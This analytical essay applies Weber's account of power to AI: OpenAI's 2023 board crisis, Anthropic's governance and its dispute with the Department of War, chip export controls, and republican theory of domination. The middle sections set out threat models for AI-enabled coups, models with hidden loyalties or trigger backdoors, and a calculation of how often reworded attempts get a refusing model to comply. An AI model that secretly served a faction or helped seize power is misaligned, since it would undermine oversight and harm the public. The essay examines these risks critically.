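Weber also noticed that a well-organised staff will work for almost anyone who takes over its leadership. An occupying army can keep a country's officials and replace only the most senior ones. When Bismarck retired, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on without him. Weber thought this continuity explained why France, after so many changes of ruler, had coups rather than revolutions. Someone who wants to control a population can therefore do so much more quickly by capturing a working administration than by building one.

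However, a ruler may not know what his officials are doing. Weber described the political master as a dilettante facing trained experts, who try to keep their knowledge secret. Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. An absolute monarch was especially helpless because he learned about the administration only from his own officials. A constitutional king could often control his officials better because he could also hear public criticism of them.

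A ruler's need for officials does not by itself give them power. Weber pointed out that societies which left all the work to slaves could not do without them, but the slaves did not rule. A single official can neither start the administration nor stop it. To restrain a ruler, officials have to act together, and it helps if they have somewhere else to go.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees had both advantages in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Greg Brockman, the company's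 president, who had co-founded it with Altman, resigned the same day.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

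OpenAI's directors had legal authority and exercised it by firing Altman. But they also needed a staff to keep the company running without him, and all of Weber's motives for obedience worked against them. Many employees were attached to Altman. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale looked doomed if he didn't return. The directors' brief explanation did little to persuade anyone that they had used their authority properly. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power, could give the employees the means to continue their work elsewhere.

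The directors' legal right still gave them some power. Altman could not return without an agreement with them, and in the negotiations he and Brockman gave up their seats on the board. Altman also accepted an investigation into the affair, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept their authority over a nearly empty company. So they may have been able to end OpenAI, though not to run it. The employees claimed in their letter that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

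It is unclear whether a better-prepared board would have succeeded. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders. If they had won over Murati and given detailed reasons, more employees might have been willing to stay. It is also unclear how many would have left, but the directors could not risk finding out, so the threat was enough to make them back down.

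Few other workforces could do this. Skilled AI researchers were scarce, they could organise within a weekend, and one of the world's richest companies had promised to hire them. The benefits agency's 2,000 caseworkers would find it harder, since no rival agency is waiting to hire them all.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's rules about who controls it are much more elaborate. They appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public in November. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement. Four of the five share classes matter here.

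| Class | Who holds it | Votes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% in total on most matters | No special limit |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | Until fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No end date |
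| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Becomes class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

As with Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers, the percentages are misleading. If the founders agree, their share wins every ordinary vote and the 49.9% cannot change the result. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that they generally will not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it is split in the same proportions as the public's class A votes, so the public decides. A disagreement among the seven founders could therefore give the other shareholders all the voting power without anyone buying or selling a share.

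The founders keep this control even if they give away most of their wealth, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Google paid about $10 billion for Anthropic shares and Broadcom about $1 billion. Neither company can outvote the founders, but both also supply Anthropic with computing equipment, which gives them a basis of power that does not depend on votes.

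The trust, by contrast, has the right to elect most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Its chair, Neil Shah, leads a global health organisation, and the other three trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. None of the four made a career of training AI models, so they face Anthropic's researchers much as Weber's political master faced his officials. Independent evaluators such as METR could tell them things that the company's staff might not, as public critics did for a constitutional king.

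A right to elect a majority also gives less control if seats are left empty. Before the share sale, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. If the board had split along those lines, the trust's directors would have lost.

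Outsiders cannot fully judge how secure the trust is. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger reviewing the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. loops found no such mechanism in the earlier certificate of incorporation and assumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

These rights work well in disputes where everyone expects a court to enforce the result. A hostile bidder could buy every class A share and still not choose a majority of the directors. Even after the founders' share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, which would slow a takeover. But no share entitles its holder to a researcher's loyalty. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the founders objected, the employees could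 threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The founders would also have most of the shareholder votes, an advantage Altman lacked.

### If the staff were software

In both companies, the people at the top need hundreds of others who could leave. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this restraint. Seizing a state has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep things running, and they have sometimes refused. In August 1991 the heads of the army, the KGB and the interior ministry helped lead a coup in Moscow. But the special forces they wanted to send against the Russian parliament refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with AI systems that could fight and administer would not have needed the cooperation of soldiers or officials.

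The paper describes three ways this might happen. In one, a leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. If he could present the change as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign army, he would not have to deceive anyone about whom the systems served.

A few people at a developer could also hide a model's loyalty by training it to appear law-abiding while secretly serving them. If the army, the police and the ministries all bought that model, its copies might behave normally in each of them until those people were ready to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which largely follows the paper, cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger and then to act harmfully. This behaviour could survive the usual safety training. The experiment makes hidden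 loyalties more plausible, but reacting to a trigger is much simpler than plotting for years on somebody's behalf.

A small group could have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's. The group could run many thousands of copies to plan a coup, break into military computers or design weapons, while its opponents relied on human experts and weaker models.

Replacing a human staff with copies of one model also removes many chances for somebody to refuse an order. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 soldiers, each of whom obeys with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If 100 copies of a model that also obeys with probability 0.99 control the weapons instead, and all react in the same way, the chance is 0.99. Human refusals are not really independent, since soldiers watch one another and may rebel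 together, but using copies of one model still removes many chances for refusal.

At the benefits agency, if AI agents raised the chance that somebody carries out the order from 0.5 to 0.95, the agency head's chance of getting his way would rise from 0.14 to about 0.27. It might rise further, because caseworkers who no longer handle the list cannot warn the claimants or testify for them in court.

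Weber thought that a ruler could drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards helpless subjects if he and his bodyguards had an obvious common interest against them. But the bodyguards still needed some reason to obey him. Reliable AI bodyguards would obey without one, and they would themselves be part of the means of administration that the ruler controls. Holding model weights and chips would then come much closer to having power. That power would also be easier to use, because the ruler would no longer have to reveal his plans to people who might object.

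The leader would still need some people. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that AI agents in companies move power within the organisation to whoever sets their goals and permissions, rather than abolishing it. A president who ordered an AI army would be as much of a layman before its engineers as Frederick the Great was before his officials. If the engineers had secretly made the army loyal to themselves, he might discover during the coup that he had been serving their ends. He would need far fewer people than before and could watch or bribe them more easily, but he would depend more on each of them.

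### What could stop an AI-enabled coup

A coup requires weapons, vehicles and control of buildings, and a model cannot physically occupy a parliament. As long as humans operate most of the equipment and hold the buildings, they can refuse to take part. An AI company's data centres also need electricity and repairs, and a battalion loyal to the government could surround one. After a coup, the new ruler would still need banks to honour his payments and local officials to accept his signature. A sudden coup by an AI company therefore looks unlikely unless the company has first put its systems into an army or built its own army.

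A leader already in office faces much less of an obstacle, because he has the army, the treasury and the authority to sign orders. He mainly lacks people willing to carry out illegal orders. 80,000 Hours describes how such a leader could use AI surveillance and policing to subdue the opposition. He would not need a single dramatic seizure of power, so officials and voters might never face an obvious moment to resist.

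Rivals are another check, because a group with only a few months' lead over them may not have enough of an advantage for a coup. They could use their own systems to find hidden loyalties or defend military networks. This check works best against a developer that relies on exclusive access. A president who controls the country's only army has little to fear from a company with an equally good model, unless the company can withhold something he needs. Competition may even make matters worse if armies remove human checks for fear of falling behind.

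AI systems do not yet reliably do what their holders want. If a leader replaced his officials with them, his orders might go wrong in ways he could not predict or correct.

Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders. The similarity of the copies would then protect the public, because if one refused to fire on a crowd, the others probably would too, and nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. 80,000 Hours also suggests that military systems should require several independent authorisations for extreme actions, so that no commander could order one alone.

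However, a model's refusal only constrains people who cannot get around it. A human officer who rejects an illegal order remembers it and may report it, but someone with private access to a model can start again with different wording. If the model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance that it complies at least once. Monitoring would help if the person making the attempts could not switch it off. People inside a developer may also have access to versions without safeguards, which is why 80,000 Hours wants companies to restrict that access. A leader who controls the courts can also have an illegal order ruled lawful.

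Above all, someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. The leaders of the coup in Moscow had no such way to change the soldiers who refused. Training a model to obey the law therefore restrains its holder only if people the holder cannot dismiss have to approve any change to it.

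## Who prevailed when governments and AI companies disagreed?

In early 2026 the US military had copies of Claude installed on its own classified systems, under a contract that forbade two uses. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop both restrictions, and Anthropic publicly refused. Open disputes like this one come closest to testing power in Weber's sense, because each side tries to get its way while the other resists. Interpreting the outcome requires asking who held the resource, who could direct its use, who acted and who got their way, since these may be different parties. The outcome is only evidence of the capacity to prevail, and equating the two would be the exercise fallacy.

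### Two exceptions to "all lawful purposes"

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the military began using Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says that by February 2026 the military relied on the model widely for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. Over that period, Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

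In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new wording by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

Anthropic could afford to lose the department as a customer. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year. On Emerson's account, a customer has little power over a supplier that depends on it so little. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the department's classified networks, so the department was probably the more dependent of the two.

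But the government could threaten much more than the contract. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google are defence contractors that supply Anthropic with compute. If they had complied fully, Anthropic could have lost most of the chips it runs on, even though the government owned none of them.

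Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the department, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes, though it said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. The two companies' stated limits were therefore closer than the quarrel suggested. Much of the disagreement was about who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable.

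Other agencies followed the president's order quickly. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reports that the Treasury announced it would drop Claude and that the State Department switched its chatbot to OpenAI's model. Three of Anthropic's trade deals fell through, and other potential partners delayed talks.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. His department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The formal letter was narrower than the announcement. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. Amazon and Google could still supply chips.

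### Could Anthropic switch off the military's copy?

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or send harmful updates during a military operation it disapproved of. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum behind the designation, mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The press had linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael thought the episode raised the concern that Anthropic might disable its software, while Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

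Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, denied that the company could do this. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes his declaration that Anthropic had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log into the department's systems. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, he also testified under oath that Claude ran on a network cut off from the outside and that Anthropic could not update the model without the department's knowledge and action.

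The appeals court that later heard the case did not need to reject this testimony to answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Both points seem right. Anthropic had no power over the installed copy, but it decided what the next version would do, and a military that refused every update would fall behind within months.

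Anthropic replied that the department could test a model before installing it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in July, government lawyers said that AI models were too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware. Anthropic's own experiment lends their claim some support, because it found that hidden triggers could survive safety training. Neomi Rao, one of the appeal judges, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

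The argument is flawed because it applies to every developer. OpenAI also trains each new version of its models, and the department has no more insight into them than into Anthropic's. Anthropic was different because it had openly refused a contract term.

### Two laws and two courts

The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. It challenged the use of a defence procurement statute before Judge Rita Lin in a federal district court in California. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear its challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

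On March 26, Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the government's measures but did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to move to other suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), its judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had won in California and lost in Washington within two weeks, though both rulings were provisional and dealt with different laws.

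Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. By then she had seen the government's record justifying its actions, which she called "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing the company for criticising it. One of her reasons was that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she thought nobody who truly feared sabotage would do that.

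Lawyers sympathetic to the department disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The ruling left the designation under the 2018 act in place, and Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

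On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good reasons or bad. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its political views.

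Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that a word next to "sabotage" must refer to subversion and deceit, which does not describe a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, agrees with her and warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a tool for coercing suppliers.

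The two courts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the other statute, which defines the risk more narrowly. The courts do differ over why the government acted. Lin pointed out that the department was still interested in Claude, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage. But the department could want Claude and still object to its supplier's conditions, which is roughly what the majority believed.

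A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Hegseth wrote afterward, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

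### Who got their way, and over what?

Power in Weber's sense concerns a particular matter, and this dispute contained several.

| Matter | What the government wanted | What Anthropic wanted | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms for using Claude | Any lawful use | Two exceptions | No agreement |
| A frontier model for the military | A supplier that accepts any lawful use | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI has a contract |
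| Claude in the department's supply chain | Removal | Continued use with the two exceptions | Exclusion upheld; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| Anthropic's business with other agencies and contractors | A sweeping ban | No ban | Lin ruled against the government, which may appeal |

Anthropic prevailed in the dispute over its own terms. The government made about the most severe threat a customer can make, carried out much of it, and still did not get Anthropic to sign. In Dahl's terms, the government's power (M) over that response was close to zero. But Anthropic wanted its restrictions to prevent certain uses of AI, and it had little power to do so. Although it could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, another developer could supply a comparable model for them within hours.

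The department replaced a supplier it distrusted, but it ended up without Claude, which it had first wanted to use without restrictions. It may have gained more from the judgment than from what happened to Anthropic. Henderson pointed out that the next supplier will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If OpenAI objects to a future use of its models, the department will be able to make a stronger threat than it could in February, unless the full court overturns the judgment.

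Anthropic held the weights of Claude throughout, and the department held only a copy. But the government had authority over Anthropic's other customers and suppliers, and OpenAI was willing to take Anthropic's place. A threat model based only on who held the weights would have omitted both facts and overstated Anthropic's power. It would have correctly predicted that nobody would force Anthropic to train a Claude it did not want to train, but the government did not try to compel this in court, so whether it could have is unknown.

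### Chips that Washington does not own

Export controls are a longer-running test of a state's power over resources that others own. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind TSMC in Taiwan as well as Nvidia in California. The government does not need to own the chips, because it can punish the companies that make and ship them.

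Nvidia resisted by designing slower chips that fell just under the limits, and the government responded by tightening the limits. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, and that summer the government relented in return for 15% of the revenue.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further, dropping its presumption of refusal for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and judging each application separately. It measured chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, which is under the limit of 21,000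 for case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it did not qualify.

A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. Exports of any chip model to China could not exceed half of what the maker had sold to American customers, and buyers had to show that the military would not use the chips. The government also collected a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing.

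Chinese officials then resisted too. They had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and at first they also held up the H200, because they wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Washington's control over exports did not let it force China to accept the chips.

Even the power to refuse has gaps, because of smuggling and because Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad. Still, these companies would almost certainly have owned more than their small share of the world's AI compute if Nvidia had been free to sell to them. The US government prevailed over Nvidia for most of this period. Nvidia prevailed on the H20 and the H200 by persuading the president, who could have kept refusing.

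### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can also act against a state's armed forces if it runs the computers they use. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees were already protesting the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had switched off some of the storage and AI services the unit used.

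Smith said that Microsoft had found support for parts of the article in its own business records, without reading the customer's data. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Because Microsoft owned the servers, it could enforce those terms in an afternoon without going to court. Anthropic's contract contained a similar prohibition, but its model was installed on the customer's machines.

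Microsoft got its way over its own services, but it may have had no effect on the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its recordings elsewhere within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit still had the data, and Microsoft could only keep it off its own cloud. Microsoft's refusal was also limited, since it continued to supply the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity.

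Press reports gave the unit weeks of warning. A sudden shutdown might have deprived it of the recordings, at least for some time, and would have been a much harder test of how far it depended on Microsoft.

### A request to stop breaking codes

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, seems to have got what it wanted from AI companies without any public order. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal the results, and that the request stayed secret for months.

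Sources differ on how far the companies complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says all three paused. Two people familiar with the matter said Google's cryptography research had virtually stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had stopped.

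OpenAI and Anthropic replied on December 5 in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They announced no pause. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they defended testing models for such abilities, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Readers could take the statement as support for the government's policy or as a polite objection to it.

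The companies held the models, the chips and the findings. The NSA started with none of these and learned of the findings from the companies. If the companies paused because the NSA asked, it had considerable power over them in this matter. If they would have paused anyway, out of fear of what they had found, they merely agreed with it. Sam Altman's public remarks suggest agreement, since he said the government was right to make such decisions, but he had good reason to sound agreeable because the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers about nine months earlier. The accounts of Reuters' sources suggest the opposite, since they described frustration among researchers and complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months.

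The NSA is considering restrictions that could require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding or who would enforce them. Even if binding, they would constrain only people the US government can reach. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research themselves, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption programs.

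### Disputes that nobody hears about

These four cases are a poor sample of relations between governments and AI companies. A disagreement usually becomes public only if someone refuses to give way or someone else talks to a journalist, and a company that expects to lose has good reason to comply quietly.

Suppose officials make 100 demands of AI companies over several years. The companies comply with 80 in private because they think resisting would be hopeless. They fight the other 20 in public and win 10. Anyone who followed the news would conclude that officials get their way half the time, when they got their way in 90 cases out of 100.

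The error can also run in the opposite direction. Officials may have considered another 100 demands and dropped them because the companies would certainly have refused. If those count as defeats, officials could have got their way in 90 cases out of 200, or 45%, and the public record would look the same. In 1984, the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein described a related problem with court cases. People settle when the outcome is obvious, so the cases that go to trial tend to be close ones, and the share that plaintiffs win is weak evidence of how strongly the law favours them.

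Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers before the dispute began, and the two restrictions that made headlines were the ones it had kept. The sample may therefore leave out cases where a company gave in to government pressure before any open dispute. But Anthropic may have relaxed the other terms for commercial reasons, without being pressed, and an outsider who sees only the new terms cannot tell which happened.

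Public disputes are also unusual because the parties may be acting with an audience in mind. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and a company that markets itself as the responsible developer benefits from being seen to refuse. Both sides may behave differently over a request that nobody else knows about.

The dispute may make later ones harder to see. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the D.C. Circuit's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. Another Law360 article, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, suggests that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, which the designation does not require. A contractor that drops them concedes something the government has not asked for, and the decision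 may appear only in the contractor's software budget.

VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than the public knows. If that is right, any list of disputes omits some of the government's largest successes against AI companies. It would also omit the companies' unpublicized successes, such as a rule that officials never proposed because a developer had said it would move its data centres abroad.

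## Is power dangerous while it goes unused?

Suppose a developer could cut off every hospital in a country from its model, but has never done so or threatened to. This power would not appear in any list of disputes. The hospitals might still object that it is wrong in itself, because they can keep working as they do only as long as the developer lets them. Or they might object that it is a risk, because the developer may one day misuse it. People often treat these as one objection, but the first depends on a moral argument and the second on a forecast.

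### The kindly master

The moral argument comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans called a master's relationship to a slave *dominatio*, and thought the slave unfree even under a kind master. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) develops this idea into a theory of freedom. It starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free if others leave all the doors in front of them open. Pettit objects that a doorkeeper may still have the power to shut any door at will, in which case people walk through only because the doorkeeper allows it.

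One can set out the argument about the kindly master in three premises:

1. A person makes a choice freely only if they do not need anybody's permission to make it.
2. If somebody else can interfere in the choice at will, and only their own goodwill holds them back, the person needs their permission.
3. A kindly master can interfere in his slave's choices at will, and only his goodwill holds him back.

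Lovett and Pettit (2019) hold in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a choice is free insofar as nobody else can interfere in it unchecked. Interference includes preventing people from doing what they choose, penalising them for it, threatening a penalty, and deceiving them about the options. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes. Republicans call the master's position domination.

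On this view, kindness improves the slave's life but does not make him freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference over time. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would become freer as he got better at flattering his master. Pettit told Persuasion that American colonists had a similar complaint in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

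The theory does not condemn all power to interfere. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with a day's notice. When she begs for a drink, Bob refuses, but he is following her instructions and so does not dominate her. Republican theorists hope citizens can control the state in roughly the same way.

They also worry mainly about the basic liberties, such as speaking, choosing where to live and changing jobs. Total protection is impossible, so Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

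### A master who will certainly never interfere

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the first premise. According to Goldwater, they think the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere, so a master who was certain never to interfere would take away no freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. Kramer concludes that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free, as Simpson (2017) reports in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*.

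Carter and Kramer do not think that real slaves were free. Real masters interfered a great deal, and a slave who would be whipped for speaking his mind was not free to speak and go unpunished. Carter argues that the two theories give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, perhaps because uncontrolled power and interference usually occur together.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a kindly master will turn against his slave this year, and nothing could stop him if he did. The slave's risk of interference is 1%. A free woman has a neighbour who would certainly attack her if he could, but locks and police would stop him 99 times in 100, so her risk is also 1%. If only probability matters, the master and the neighbour threaten freedom equally. But republicans say that the master dominates the slave, while the neighbour hardly dominates the woman at all.

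In each product, the first number is the chance that someone will try, and the second is the chance that they will prevail if they do, which is power in Weber's sense. Carter and Kramer care about the product, whereas republicans object to the power even when the product is tiny. Lovett and Pettit also consider probability, but they want protection that makes interference unlikely to succeed however hostile the other person becomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that republicans aim to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character.

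The example of the kindly master makes the republican view very persuasive, perhaps more than it should. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl as saying that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", because so many things are wrong with it.

A slave has no standing in law and his master can sell him, so it is hard to tell how much of our reaction comes from the master's unused power alone. The gentle giant is a cleaner test because his power is the only thing about him that anyone could object to, and many people will feel less sure that his neighbours are unfree. Simpson suspects that the disagreement is partly about wording. "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like domination, while "she could interfere, but she will not" sounds like reassurance.

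Niko Kolodny, another critic Pettit discusses, thinks the real complaint about slavery is inferiority to another person. In his view, greater power makes somebody inferior only if it enters into the relationship, for instance because the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or because the weaker one submits. The difference in power matters less if the weaker person can easily leave. Pettit replies that people under a despot will surely complain first about being at his mercy, and only then about their rank. Both complaints seem reasonable, and they are compatible.

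### Three kind masters

Simpson himself objects that nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere together but none of whom could do so alone. If one is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson argues that if all three are kind, the slave still depends on their goodwill, because nothing else prevents two of them from joining forces.

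The same is true of everyone who lives among other people. The customers in a café could join together to throw out any newcomer. The police might protect the newcomer, but then somebody has to control the police and the state behind them. Republican theorists give this task to the people, who can resist a government that abuses its power. But a people with that much strength can also crush any individual. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with some reliance on other people's virtue.

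Lovett and Pettit answer that a group does not have an ability just because its members could form a plan. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two men who live nearby each want to attack her. They could succeed only together, but neither knows what the other wants. They cannot yet attack her as a team, so they do not dominate her. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early 20th century might all know that if one of them ordered a Black customer out, the rest would back him up. The white customers then dominate the Black customer even if nobody says a word.

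This is a good answer to the claim that every possible group dominates everyone. But Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters might find it very easy to make a plan, and that the slave would then have reason to fear them before they had made one. They call this a probability of future domination, so here they too have to rely on a forecast.

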